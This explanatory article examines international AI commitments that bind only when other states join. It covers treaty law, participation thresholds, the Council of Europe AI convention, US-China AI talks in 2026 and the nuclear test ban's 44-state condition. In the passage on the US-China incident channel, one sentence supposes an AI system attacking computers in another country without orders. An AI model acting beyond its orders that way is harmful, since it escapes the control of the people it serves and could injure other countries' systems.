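# International AI commitments that take effect only when other states are bound

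## How a state's commitment can be made to depend on other states

Governments and researchers have proposed many limits on the development of advanced AI, including caps on the computation a developer may use to train one model. A state that adopts such a cap alone slows its own companies and armed forces but does little to reduce the danger from a rival's systems. It might well accept the cap if the rival were also bound by it. Two governments can therefore both continue development even though each is willing to stop if the other does.

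In a conditional commitment, a state makes a promise now that becomes binding when a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs. In a *treaty-contingent commitment*, the trigger is the entry into force of a stated international agreement. A *reciprocal commitment* binds a state only while another state observes the same or a matching limit. Both address a state's fear of moving alone. They do much less to prevent cheating, because a government that would most like to be the only one still training AI systems can sign, wait for its rival to stop, and continue in secret. Conditional commitments therefore need *verification*, the methods states use to check that others are keeping a commitment.

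### From signature to a treaty in force

International law has settled terms for the period between a state's promise and its legal obligation. Most of them come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade-related treaties, describes the Convention as a codification of customary law, meaning rules that bind states through their established practice whether or not they have joined the treaty. This matters for an agreement between the two leading AI powers because China is a party to the Convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

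Once negotiators have agreed on a treaty's text, a representative of each state signs it. If the treaty requires ratification, the signature does not yet bind the state to its terms. *Ratification* is the international act by which a state consents to be bound, usually after some approval at home (in the United States, a two-thirds vote of the Senate). The state completes ratification by handing over a document. For most multilateral treaties, the document goes to a *depositary*, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. States that want to be bound sooner can skip ratification, because Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows signature alone to bind a state if the treaty says so.

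*Entry into force* is when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Until then, a ratifying state is a "contracting State" in the Convention's terms, and it becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Every other state is a *non-party*, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for it without its consent.

A treaty can enter into force long after a state ratifies it. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's print of the Convention (1980), the United Kingdom deposited its ratification on 25 June 1971, but the Convention bound no state until it entered into force eight and a half years later, on 27 January 1980.

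### What the condition can be

Negotiators may write whatever condition they like for entry into force. If they write none, Article 24 supplies a strict one: every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text must consent before the treaty binds any of them. (The clause on entry into force operates from the day the negotiators adopt the text; otherwise it would have to wait for itself.)

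The simplest condition is a *participation threshold* that counts states. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications to take effect and had 118 members in February 2026, according to Wikipedia. No single government can block such a treaty if enough others are willing to join. But the count doesn't depend on which states join, so 35 states with no advanced AI chips could bring an AI treaty with the same threshold into force.

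A treaty can instead set its threshold as a share of some activity. The ozone treaty used consumption of the chemicals it controls, and the climate treaties use emissions. For AI, the natural measure would be computing capacity. The percentage determines which states hold a veto. If the treaty requires states with three-quarters of the world's capacity to join, any state with more than a quarter can alone keep it from taking effect.

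Under a *named-state condition*, a treaty takes effect only after every state on a list has ratified it. The nuclear test ban treaty lists 44 states. Each listed state has a veto and can keep the treaty from binding states that ratified long ago. A state whose refusal to join prevents or weakens an agreement is a *holdout*, and with a list, everyone knows in advance which holdouts would block the treaty.

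A commitment can also be made to take effect only when a different treaty enters into force. The usual case is a national law that takes effect "when the convention is in force". Such a law has no effect until the convention meets its threshold for entry into force, so states that refuse to join can delay it, and the legislature that passed it has no control over the date.

A condition that requires matching conduct by a rival is the hardest to administer. Ratification produces a dated document, and Article 77 makes the depositary responsible for telling states when the required number of ratifications has been received. But a depositary cannot certify that a rival has stopped training large models, so somebody has to judge the facts. If each side judges for itself, each can declare the condition unmet when that suits it. One remedy is *staged implementation*, in which states take on obligations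 in steps, and each step may depend on completion or verification of the last.

A condition for a treaty to take effect does not automatically become a condition for it to remain in effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals have reduced the number of parties below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. A state that joins an AI agreement because its rival is in it, and wants to be released if the rival leaves, must negotiate a separate clause.

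### Before the trigger, and after a breach

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restricts what states may do before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already ratified has the same duty, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed.

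Before a treaty takes effect, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires much less of signatories than the treaty itself will. Suppose two governments sign a cap on training runs and one of them completes a larger run the following month. It has not broken the cap, which does not yet bind it, but whether it has violated Article 18 depends on the treaty's purpose. Building the system would defeat a treaty meant to prevent systems above a certain level from ever existing, but not one meant to slow the general pace of development. The Convention does not define the undue delay in entry into force that would end the Article 18 obligation, and the conciliation procedure in its annex covers disputes about invalidity, termination and suspension, but not Article 18.

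Governments that cannot wait for a treaty to enter into force can agree to apply all or part of it beforehand, through *provisional application* under Article 25. Limits could then begin on the day of signature. The weakness is that, unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 sets no notice period. For treaties in force that have no withdrawal clause, Article 56 requires at least twelve months' notice where it permits withdrawal at all.

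Once a treaty is in force, Article 60 governs the response to a *material breach*, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may terminate it or suspend it in whole or in part. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do the same by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty in its relations with the violator. If the breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself.

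Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example of this last situation. A cap on AI training would probably qualify too, because a state that keeps to the cap while another breaks it falls behind in its relations with all the others. General treaty law therefore provides some reciprocity even when the negotiators wrote none into the treaty. The process is slow, though, because a state that wants to suspend the treaty must notify the other parties under Article 65 and then allow at least three months for objections, "except in cases of special urgency". Any provision on breach in the treaty itself takes precedence over Article 60, so negotiators who fear a fast violation would have reason to write one.

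### The Hague clause of 1907

Under Article 60, a party to a humanitarian treaty may not respond to a breach by suspending the provisions that protect people. States had earlier tried nearly the opposite. The 1907 Hague Convention on the laws of war on land forbade, among other things, killing prisoners and pillaging towns, but under Article 2 its rules applied between parties "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. The Nuremberg tribunal later quoted it in its judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces.

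The condition is a strict form of reciprocity because the rules apply only if every state at war has ratified them. If ten states are at war and nine have ratified, the rules do not apply even between two of the nine fighting where the tenth has no soldiers. The same conference adopted a milder condition in its convention on the opening of hostilities, which took effect "in case of war between two or more of the Contracting Powers", according to the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

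The 1907 land-war convention applied only if every state at war was a party to it. The First World War did not meet this strict test even on its first day, because Serbia had signed the convention but not ratified it. Montenegro had not ratified it either, nor had the Ottoman Empire, Italy and Bulgaria, which entered the war later. Read literally, the requirement released Britain, France, Germany and Russia from the 1907 rules even towards one another, leaving them with an 1899 convention that had a similar clause.

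For the most part, governments did not claim that freedom. Cameron's *The ICRC in the First World War* (2016) examines how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that watches over the laws of war, dealt with two related treaties, the 1906 convention on wounded and sick soldiers and the 1907 convention on war at sea. The committee handled accusations of violations and argued with governments over what the provisions meant, which suggests that not everyone thought the treaties had lapsed. Belligerents went on arguing in terms of rules they could have escaped on a technicality. This does not show that their armies obeyed the rules, and both sides used poison gas.

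They had some legal ground for it. In the preamble of the 1907 convention, in the National Security Archive's copy, the parties state that they did not intend to leave unforeseen cases "to the arbitrary judgment of military commanders", and they place such cases under the general principles of the law of nations, so customary law supplemented the treaty. The defence at Nuremberg invoked Article 2 again in 1946, arguing that the convention did not apply because several belligerents in the Second World War had not been parties. The tribunal found it unnecessary to decide the point, because it held that the rules had become customary law by 1939.

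By then states had begun to drop the clause. The 1929 Geneva Conventions applied between their parties even when a non-party was fighting in the same war, and the 1949 conventions kept that rule. In Article 1 of the 1949 conventions, states undertake to respect the conventions and to ensure respect for them. ILA Reporter, an Australian international-law blog, calls this article central to effective compliance. According to the ICRC's commentary, no state has denounced any of the 1949 conventions since they entered into force in 1950.

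A Hague-style clause would be a mistake in an AI agreement, because any outsider that began one large training run would free all the parties from the limit, including those with no reason to fear the outsider. A party that regretted joining might even welcome the run. A pairwise rule, under which the limit goes on binding any two parties towards each other, avoids this. It would be harder for an AI agreement to abandon reciprocity altogether. An army loses little by sparing its prisoners when the enemy does not, and custom could sustain the Hague rules after their condition had failed. But a limit on AI training directly affects the parties' relative power, and no comparable body of custom supports it.

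### How high to set a threshold

Economists came to study participation thresholds through work on pollution, where each state would like the others to cut emissions and spare it the expense. Most of the reasoning can be shown with ten identical states, each of which can adopt a limit. Adopting lowers a state's own payoff by 3 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *k* states adopt, each adopter's payoff is *k* − 3 and each other state's is *k*.

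Suppose there are ten states, and each one that adopts a commitment loses 3 but provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that adopts alone has a net loss of 2, while if all ten adopt, each has a net gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it stays out, because it avoids the loss of 3 and forgoes only the benefit of 1 from its own adoption, so no state adopts without some further mechanism.

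Now suppose a treaty binds no one until four states have joined. With four members, each member gains 1 and each of the six outsiders gains 4. If one of the four refused to join, the treaty would not take effect and that state's gain would fall from 1 to 0, so it joins. A fifth state stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 4 to 2. The coalition therefore stops at exactly four, the size at which every member is needed.

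Scott Barrett's "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) describes the problem that the threshold is meant to solve. No authority can compel a state to join or stay, so an agreement lasts only if every member prefers being in to being out. Barrett found that such agreements attract many members mainly when they achieve little more than the states would have achieved without them. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, concluded that the standard model explains why cooperation fails but cannot explain treaties with wide membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Finus listed the minimum participation clause among the modifications to the model that economists had tried.

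With a threshold of ten, all ten states gain 7 if they all join, and there are no outsiders to envy. But one refusal leaves everyone with nothing, and states refuse for reasons outside the model, such as a lost election or a hostile legislature. If each state joins independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten join is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For the 44 states on the test ban's list, it is about 1%.

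The table compares four thresholds. For a state that expects each of the other nine to join with probability 0.9, the last column shows how much joining changes its expected gain.

| States required | Member's gain if exactly that many join | Outsider's gain | Chance of reaching the threshold | Change in a state's expected gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | almost 100% | −2.0 |
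| 8 | 5 | 8 | 93% | −0.7 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 74% | +1.5 |
| 10 | 7 | no outsiders | 35% | +2.7 |

The last column follows from two cases. If the others reach the threshold without this state, it loses 2 by joining. If they fall exactly one short, it gains 6 by joining, because the agreement would not take effect without it. With nine required, the two cases are equally likely, at about 39% each, so joining is worthwhile on average. With eight required, the others will usually reach the threshold alone, and the state does better by staying out. The 93% in that row therefore overstates the lower threshold's chance of success, because states that saw this calculation would not keep joining nine times in ten.

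In *Creating a good atmosphere*, a paper on the greenhouse effect, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied which ratification level is best and how likely states are to reach it. They found that the best level is fairly robust to changes in circumstances and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second result is compatible with the 1% above, because a requirement that every state ratify becomes harder to meet with each state added, while a treaty that needs only some of them has more states that could ratify it.

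Since every state would like to be an outsider, it is unclear who would vote for such a rule. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model a three-stage game in which states set the minimum number of members before deciding whether to join and what to do about emissions. The outcome is a partial coalition that the threshold keeps from breaking up. The ten-state example suggests why states might choose a threshold below full membership. A state that does not know whether it will be in or out does best on average with a threshold of ten. A state that is confident of staying out prefers the lower thresholds in the table's middle rows, which give it 8 or 9 instead of the 7 it would get from joining everyone else.

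The threshold works by threatening that the treaty will not take effect unless enough states ratify it, but the members may not wish to carry out that threat. If nine states have ratified a treaty that needs ten, the tenth knows that the others would gain 6 each by going ahead without it. The threshold therefore puts pressure on a holdout only to the extent that the others cannot easily rewrite the treaty. Article 55 also weakens the threat, because the treaty survives if a party leaves after entry into force, and that party escapes the penalty that made it join.

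For AI, the example's larger gaps are that it leaves out inequality between states, cheating and delay. If two countries do most of the world's advanced AI development, the benefit depends on those two, and each has a veto in practice whatever threshold the treaty sets. The country in the lead may also face a cost far above 3. The example excludes cheating because it treats joining and complying as the same act. If a member of the full coalition secretly broke the limit, its payoff would rise from 7 to 9 and each of the others would lose 1, so a threshold without verification may only bring together states that a cheater can exploit. The example also assumes that everything happens at once, whereas real ratifications take years. If developers pass the dangerous point during the wait, the benefit may be gone by the time the tenth state signs. A high threshold looks attractive in the table's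 last column, but it is also the most likely to cause that delay.

### Why proposed limits usually fall on compute

All of these conditions require something that states can define and count. Proposals for AI limits mostly choose *compute*, the computing capacity used to train or run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of firms make and which sit in buildings with a conspicuous demand for electricity. By contrast, a system's intelligence can't be measured before the system exists, and code and ideas can cross borders undetected. The size of a training run can also be expressed as a single number, its total *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a number, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Ten thousand chips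 that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and do useful work 40% of the time, reach that total in 29 days, well within the three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally allows for objections. However, compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger systems each year, and a treaty that waits a decade for its trigger could come into force with a cap too high to restrict much. How inspectors might count the chips and check what they are doing is a separate and difficult technical question.

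## What governments have agreed on AI: the Council of Europe convention and the US-China dialogue

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how much compute a developer may use to train an AI model. Governments have made some progress on other questions. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it. The United States and China have exchanged statements about human control of weapons and agreed to hold talks, but they have not made a treaty.

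### The Council of Europe convention

In Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe invited governments to sign its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. On its website, the Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights. For example, people significantly affected by an AI system must be able to challenge its decisions, and governments must assess the risks of the systems in use.

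Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires the consent of "five signatories, including at least three member States of the Council of Europe" before the convention can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, which is three to four months after the fifth ratification.

In late October 2026 the count stood at one. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are therefore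 necessary, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived on the last day of October, the convention could not have bound anyone before February 2027. (The Council of Europe's website already lists the EU under "Parties", but in the Vienna Convention's sense the treaty has none yet.)

None of the five has to be a leading AI state. Fifteen members of the Council of Europe have signed, including Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino. If those four ratified, the convention would enter into force, although they have fewer than a million inhabitants between them and train no leading models. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, but neither can delay the convention by failing to ratify, and neither is bound if other states bring it into force.

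This design is sensible for a human-rights treaty. If a state gives its citizens a right to challenge automated decisions about their welfare payments, they benefit whether or not other states do the same, so the state has little reason to wait for a rival. The same clause would not suit a cap on AI training, where it matters which states join.

The low threshold has not brought the convention into force quickly either. Two years after the signing ceremony, only the EU had ratified it, and the EU had little left to do. In the declaration attached to its ratification, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024 without waiting for the convention to open for signature. None of its member states has signed the convention separately, so unless some do, the three required ratifications from Council of Europe members will have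 to come from the fifteen signatories outside the EU.

China cannot currently join the convention. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it may sign. Those non-members include Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, but not China. Under Article 31, the Council of Europe may invite other states to join only after the convention has entered into force, and every party must consent.

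This makes the convention poorly suited to a reciprocal commitment between the two leading AI powers. If the US government were willing to be bound only alongside China, it would have to wait for other states to bring the treaty into force and then for all of them to agree to invite China. It also could not ratify at once with a reservation suspending its own duties until China joined, because Article 34 allows only reservations about the division of powers within federal states.

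### What the convention leaves out

If a company trained a model far larger than any that exists, the training run would normally be exempt from the convention. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the company then supplied the model to an intelligence service, the convention might still not apply, because a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The party must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

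Every state could ratify the Council of Europe convention and comply in full while the race to train more capable systems continued. The exemptions for research, intelligence uses and the armed forces cover most of what a state would fear in a rival's AI programme. One modest duty still applies to research. Under Article 25, the parties exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including on risks that have come up in research.

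Each state must address the risks that private companies create, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures.

The convention relies mainly on self-reporting for verification. Each party submits a report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and sets up its own independent body to oversee compliance. A conference of the parties discusses how well the treaty is working. No party may inspect another's data centres or laboratories. This arrangement is tolerable when a government that breaks the rules mostly harms people under its own jurisdiction, but it would not be enough for a limit that a state could gain from breaking in secret.

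Governments could try to add a limit on development later, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single small state could block a limit that larger ones wanted. A separate agreement is more practical, and the preamble anticipates "further instruments to address specific issues". A party may withdraw from the treaty at any time, for any reason, with between three and four months' notice.

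### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

The United States and China began with a much narrower subject, the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, each government published a statement affirming that humans should keep control over that decision. The leaders did not sign a joint document. The statements contained no trigger for the commitment to take effect, no verification and no provision for what would happen if one side changed its mind.

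This is hardly a reciprocal commitment. The United States had already stated in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so its restraint did not depend on China's. Neither government gave up much by agreeing. A leader who lets a machine make the launch decision loses control of the state's most important weapons, and few leaders would want that even if a rival did it. The promise can therefore hold without inspections, which would in any case require access to each state's most secret procedures.

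The 2024 statements showed that the US and Chinese governments could agree on wording about AI and weapons while competing in both. But they give little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit it did not already want.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

By 2026 AI had become part of US-China economic negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations in September. President Donald Trump and Xi held a summit a few days later, and both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

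Their accounts agree on the main points. *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the dialogue was to cover the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026) reports that the White House also expected a meeting by November.

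The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had accepted the term. The Chinese government's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the other term. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the two names probably describe the same talks. The difference would become serious in a treaty. If two states promised not to build superintelligence, but one meant a system more capable than humans at every cognitive task and the other meant any AI, they would not have agreed on what was forbidden.

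China's response emphasized advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That emphasis is compatible with cooperation on safety, but it does not suggest that the government is preparing to stop AI development.

At the September summit, the two governments promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither accepted any limit on AI development. Their promises did not depend on a third state or on a treaty.

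If an AI system attacked computers in the other country without orders, a quick message through a warning channel might still keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. But the channel does not provide the information a conditional commitment needs, because the sending government decides what to report and reports after something has gone wrong. A state that has stopped training on condition that its rival stops too needs to know about a forbidden run while it is under way, from evidence the rival does not control.

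The planned exchange of testing methods might contribute more in the long run. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed it among the dialogue's aims shortly before the leaders met again in November. If both governments measured dangerous capabilities the same way, they could at least write a trigger that meant the same thing to both. They would still have to decide who ran the tests and on which models.

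### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI as planned when they met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is less clear whether officials also held the promised session of the dialogue. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions neither a session nor a working incident channel in its account of the results. As of 11 November, the dialogue had yet to create the channel.

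The only reported result concerned military uses of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the 2024 nuclear statements, which each government published in its own words.

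Bessent also described it in two ways. In the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version, but perhaps not the second if a general had ordered the wider operation. Without a written text, each government can adopt the version that suits its own weapons programmes.

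China's published account is more general and includes no military rule, at least in the part that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua. Xi told Trump that China and the United States should cooperate to reduce the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control".

Even a written rule might achieve little if it required only that a human be present, because an officer with ten seconds to approve an attack would comply without exercising much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

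The Shenzhen understanding, like the September agreement, does not limit AI development. Bessent said so fairly directly when he distinguished the military question from the AI race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### What the two governments want

Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He sounded more accommodating on his way home, saying of himself and Xi that "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. But he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" but did not specify them.

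These remarks could be consistent, since a president can reject rules that many states write together and still accept a few that he negotiates with one rival. But Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, a limit that holds both countries back equally would have little appeal to him, because he insists that the United States is well ahead. His statement that China wants moderate regulation shows at most that both leaders would accept measures that barely constrain them.

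Xi urged coordination on safety at the Shenzhen meeting, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's. China has been asking for more international governance for some time, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. These calls for joint institutions and shared rules do not oblige China to slow down. Xi's line about human control contains no offer to stop training larger models if the United States does. A government that is behind can also recommend coordination with little risk while the leading country is refusing it, so China's willingness to accept a real limit remains untested.

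The United States is meanwhile limiting China's AI development without limiting its own. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

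The United States could later offer to relax these export controls in return for a verified cap. But the controls also give China a reason to distrust a cap, which could lock in its disadvantage. They also give China a reason to build up a domestic chip supply, which outsiders would find harder to count. The US government has not publicly linked the controls to any limit on American companies.

Some people in the industry want an agreement on the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called for coordinated pacing in an essay in September 2026, and the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" made a similar call. A company can set its own conditions for slowing its work, but it can't bind a competitor in another country or give inspectors access to that competitor's data centres, so the international part of any such plan depends on governments.

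Others do not want to wait for foreign governments. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Her post, as VOA quotes it, attaches no condition about China. Other countries could not delay such a ban by refusing to join, but critics could object that a rival would carry on. Proposals that do include such a condition, among them a US data-centre bill and a draft agreement for a halt led by the United States and China, have so far come from individual legislators and outside government.

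## The nuclear test ban treaty: 44 states that must all ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter condition for taking effect than any of today's AI agreements. It bans every nuclear explosion, but takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*. Nine of the 44 had still not ratified it, so the treaty was not in force for any state.

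### How the 44 came to be on the list

Article XIV of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), delays entry into force until 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. Annex 2 also gives the criteria for inclusion. Each state belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors.

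A reactor is a rough sign that a state could one day build a bomb, so the rule also covered Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, which nobody expected to test one. The negotiators had in mind the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India, Israel and Pakistan. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations, reports that Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that all eight join before the treaty took effect. Many other delegations, including India's, preferred a count, such as the 65 ratifications that the Chemical Weapons Convention required. A count would have allowed the treaty to take effect without India, Israel or Pakistan.

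Britain first suggested a formula that covered only states with no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. India, China and Israel objected that it singled them out. Britain then proposed a list of 37 states that were to host the monitoring system's main seismic stations or laboratories. In response, India withdrew its facilities from the system. The final list was based on which states had reactors and were members of the conference, which India could not change as easily.

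On 20 June 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, rejected any language "which would affect our sovereign right to decide" whether to join. The chair of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker, pointed out that the list did not legally affect that right. India could still refuse, but its refusal would now stop the treaty from taking effect for anyone, and other governments would press it to give way. India vetoed the text in Geneva, and supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly for a vote. Acronym calls the clause India's "cause (or excuse)" for the veto. "Excuse" has some merit, because India had also demanded a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, which it did not get, and it tested its own weapons in May 1998.

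On the day Ghose spoke, Ramaker proposed a way for the treaty to take effect without a holdout. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough. Any state that had ratified could ask for a conference, which could put the treaty into effect by a two-thirds majority. A ratifying state that disagreed could defer its own membership until the original condition was met. By this time France and the United States wanted more flexibility, because they saw that one listed state could delay the treaty indefinitely. Russia and Britain rejected the proposal outright, and China also opposed any waiver.

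Article XIV kept only a conference, called a "handwringing conference" by some delegates, at which ratifying states discuss how to speed up ratification. States cannot make reservations to the treaty's articles or annexes, and they can propose amendments only after entry into force. The 179 ratifying states therefore cannot use the treaty's own procedures to shorten the list of 44 and would have to negotiate a new agreement. The difficulty of bypassing the holdouts ought to put more pressure on them, but thirty years of pressure have not persuaded them all to ratify.

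### The nine holdouts

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the status of all nine states as of September 2026. The last column adds some of what each has done or said.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Conduct or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1996 | No | The Senate refused its consent in 1999 |
| China | 1996 | No | Denies a US accusation of secret testing |
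| Russia | 1996 | In 2000; withdrew in 2023 | Says it will test only if the United States does so first |
| Egypt | 1996 | No | Insisted in 1996 that all eight nuclear-capable states join |
| Iran | 1996 | No | Says attacks on its nuclear sites may delay the treaty further |
| Israel | 1996 | No | Had concerns in 1996 about intrusive inspections |
| India | No | No | Tested in 1998 |
| Pakistan | No | No | Tested in 1998 |
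| North Korea | No | No | Tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

American opponents argued in 1999 that the United States might need tests to keep its warheads reliable and that verification was too weak, as Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟* recounts. The first Trump administration later said it would not seek ratification. President Biden formally reversed that policy, but the reversal had no practical effect, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

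Russia was the 29th of the 44 states to ratify, according to *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* by CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty to take effect. In October 2023 Russia's parliament voted to revoke the ratification. The speaker of the upper house, Valentina Matviyenko, said the treaty would "remain a sham" unless the United States acted, according to Meduza's *Russia's Federation Council approves bill to withdraw ratification* (2023). President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. The United Nations, the treaty's depositary, dates the withdrawal of ratification to 3 November in its notice *Russian Federation* (2023).

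If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and state which "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Because it was not in force, Russia needed only a letter to withdraw its ratification. An unmet condition therefore delays new obligations and also leaves states that have already ratified free to withdraw. Russia said it wanted the same status as the United States. It in effect made its ratification depend on that of the United States, although the treaty contains no reciprocal clause between the two.

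In an article from about 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, reported that some other holdouts had linked their ratification to that of the United States. It also quoted a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. The prediction remains untested because the United States has not ratified. A holdout loses little by waiting while others also wait, since its own ratification would not be enough to bring the treaty into force. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, hopes that China, Russia and the United States might ratify together, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. That could end the waiting among those three, but six other states could still block the treaty.

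The list of holdouts did not change in 2025 or 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published a draft declaration for a September 2025 conference of ratifying states. The draft expressed regret that the nuclear powers yet to ratify had made "no tangible progress" since 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but it is not one of the 44 required states, so entry into force came no closer. In late November 2026, Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 violated the treaty's purpose and could further delay its entry into force, according to *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA.

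### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

Article IV requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. The signatories therefore had to start building it before they knew whether the treaty would take effect. They set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totaled about $3.15 billion, about 80% of it for verification, according to CTBTO (2025).

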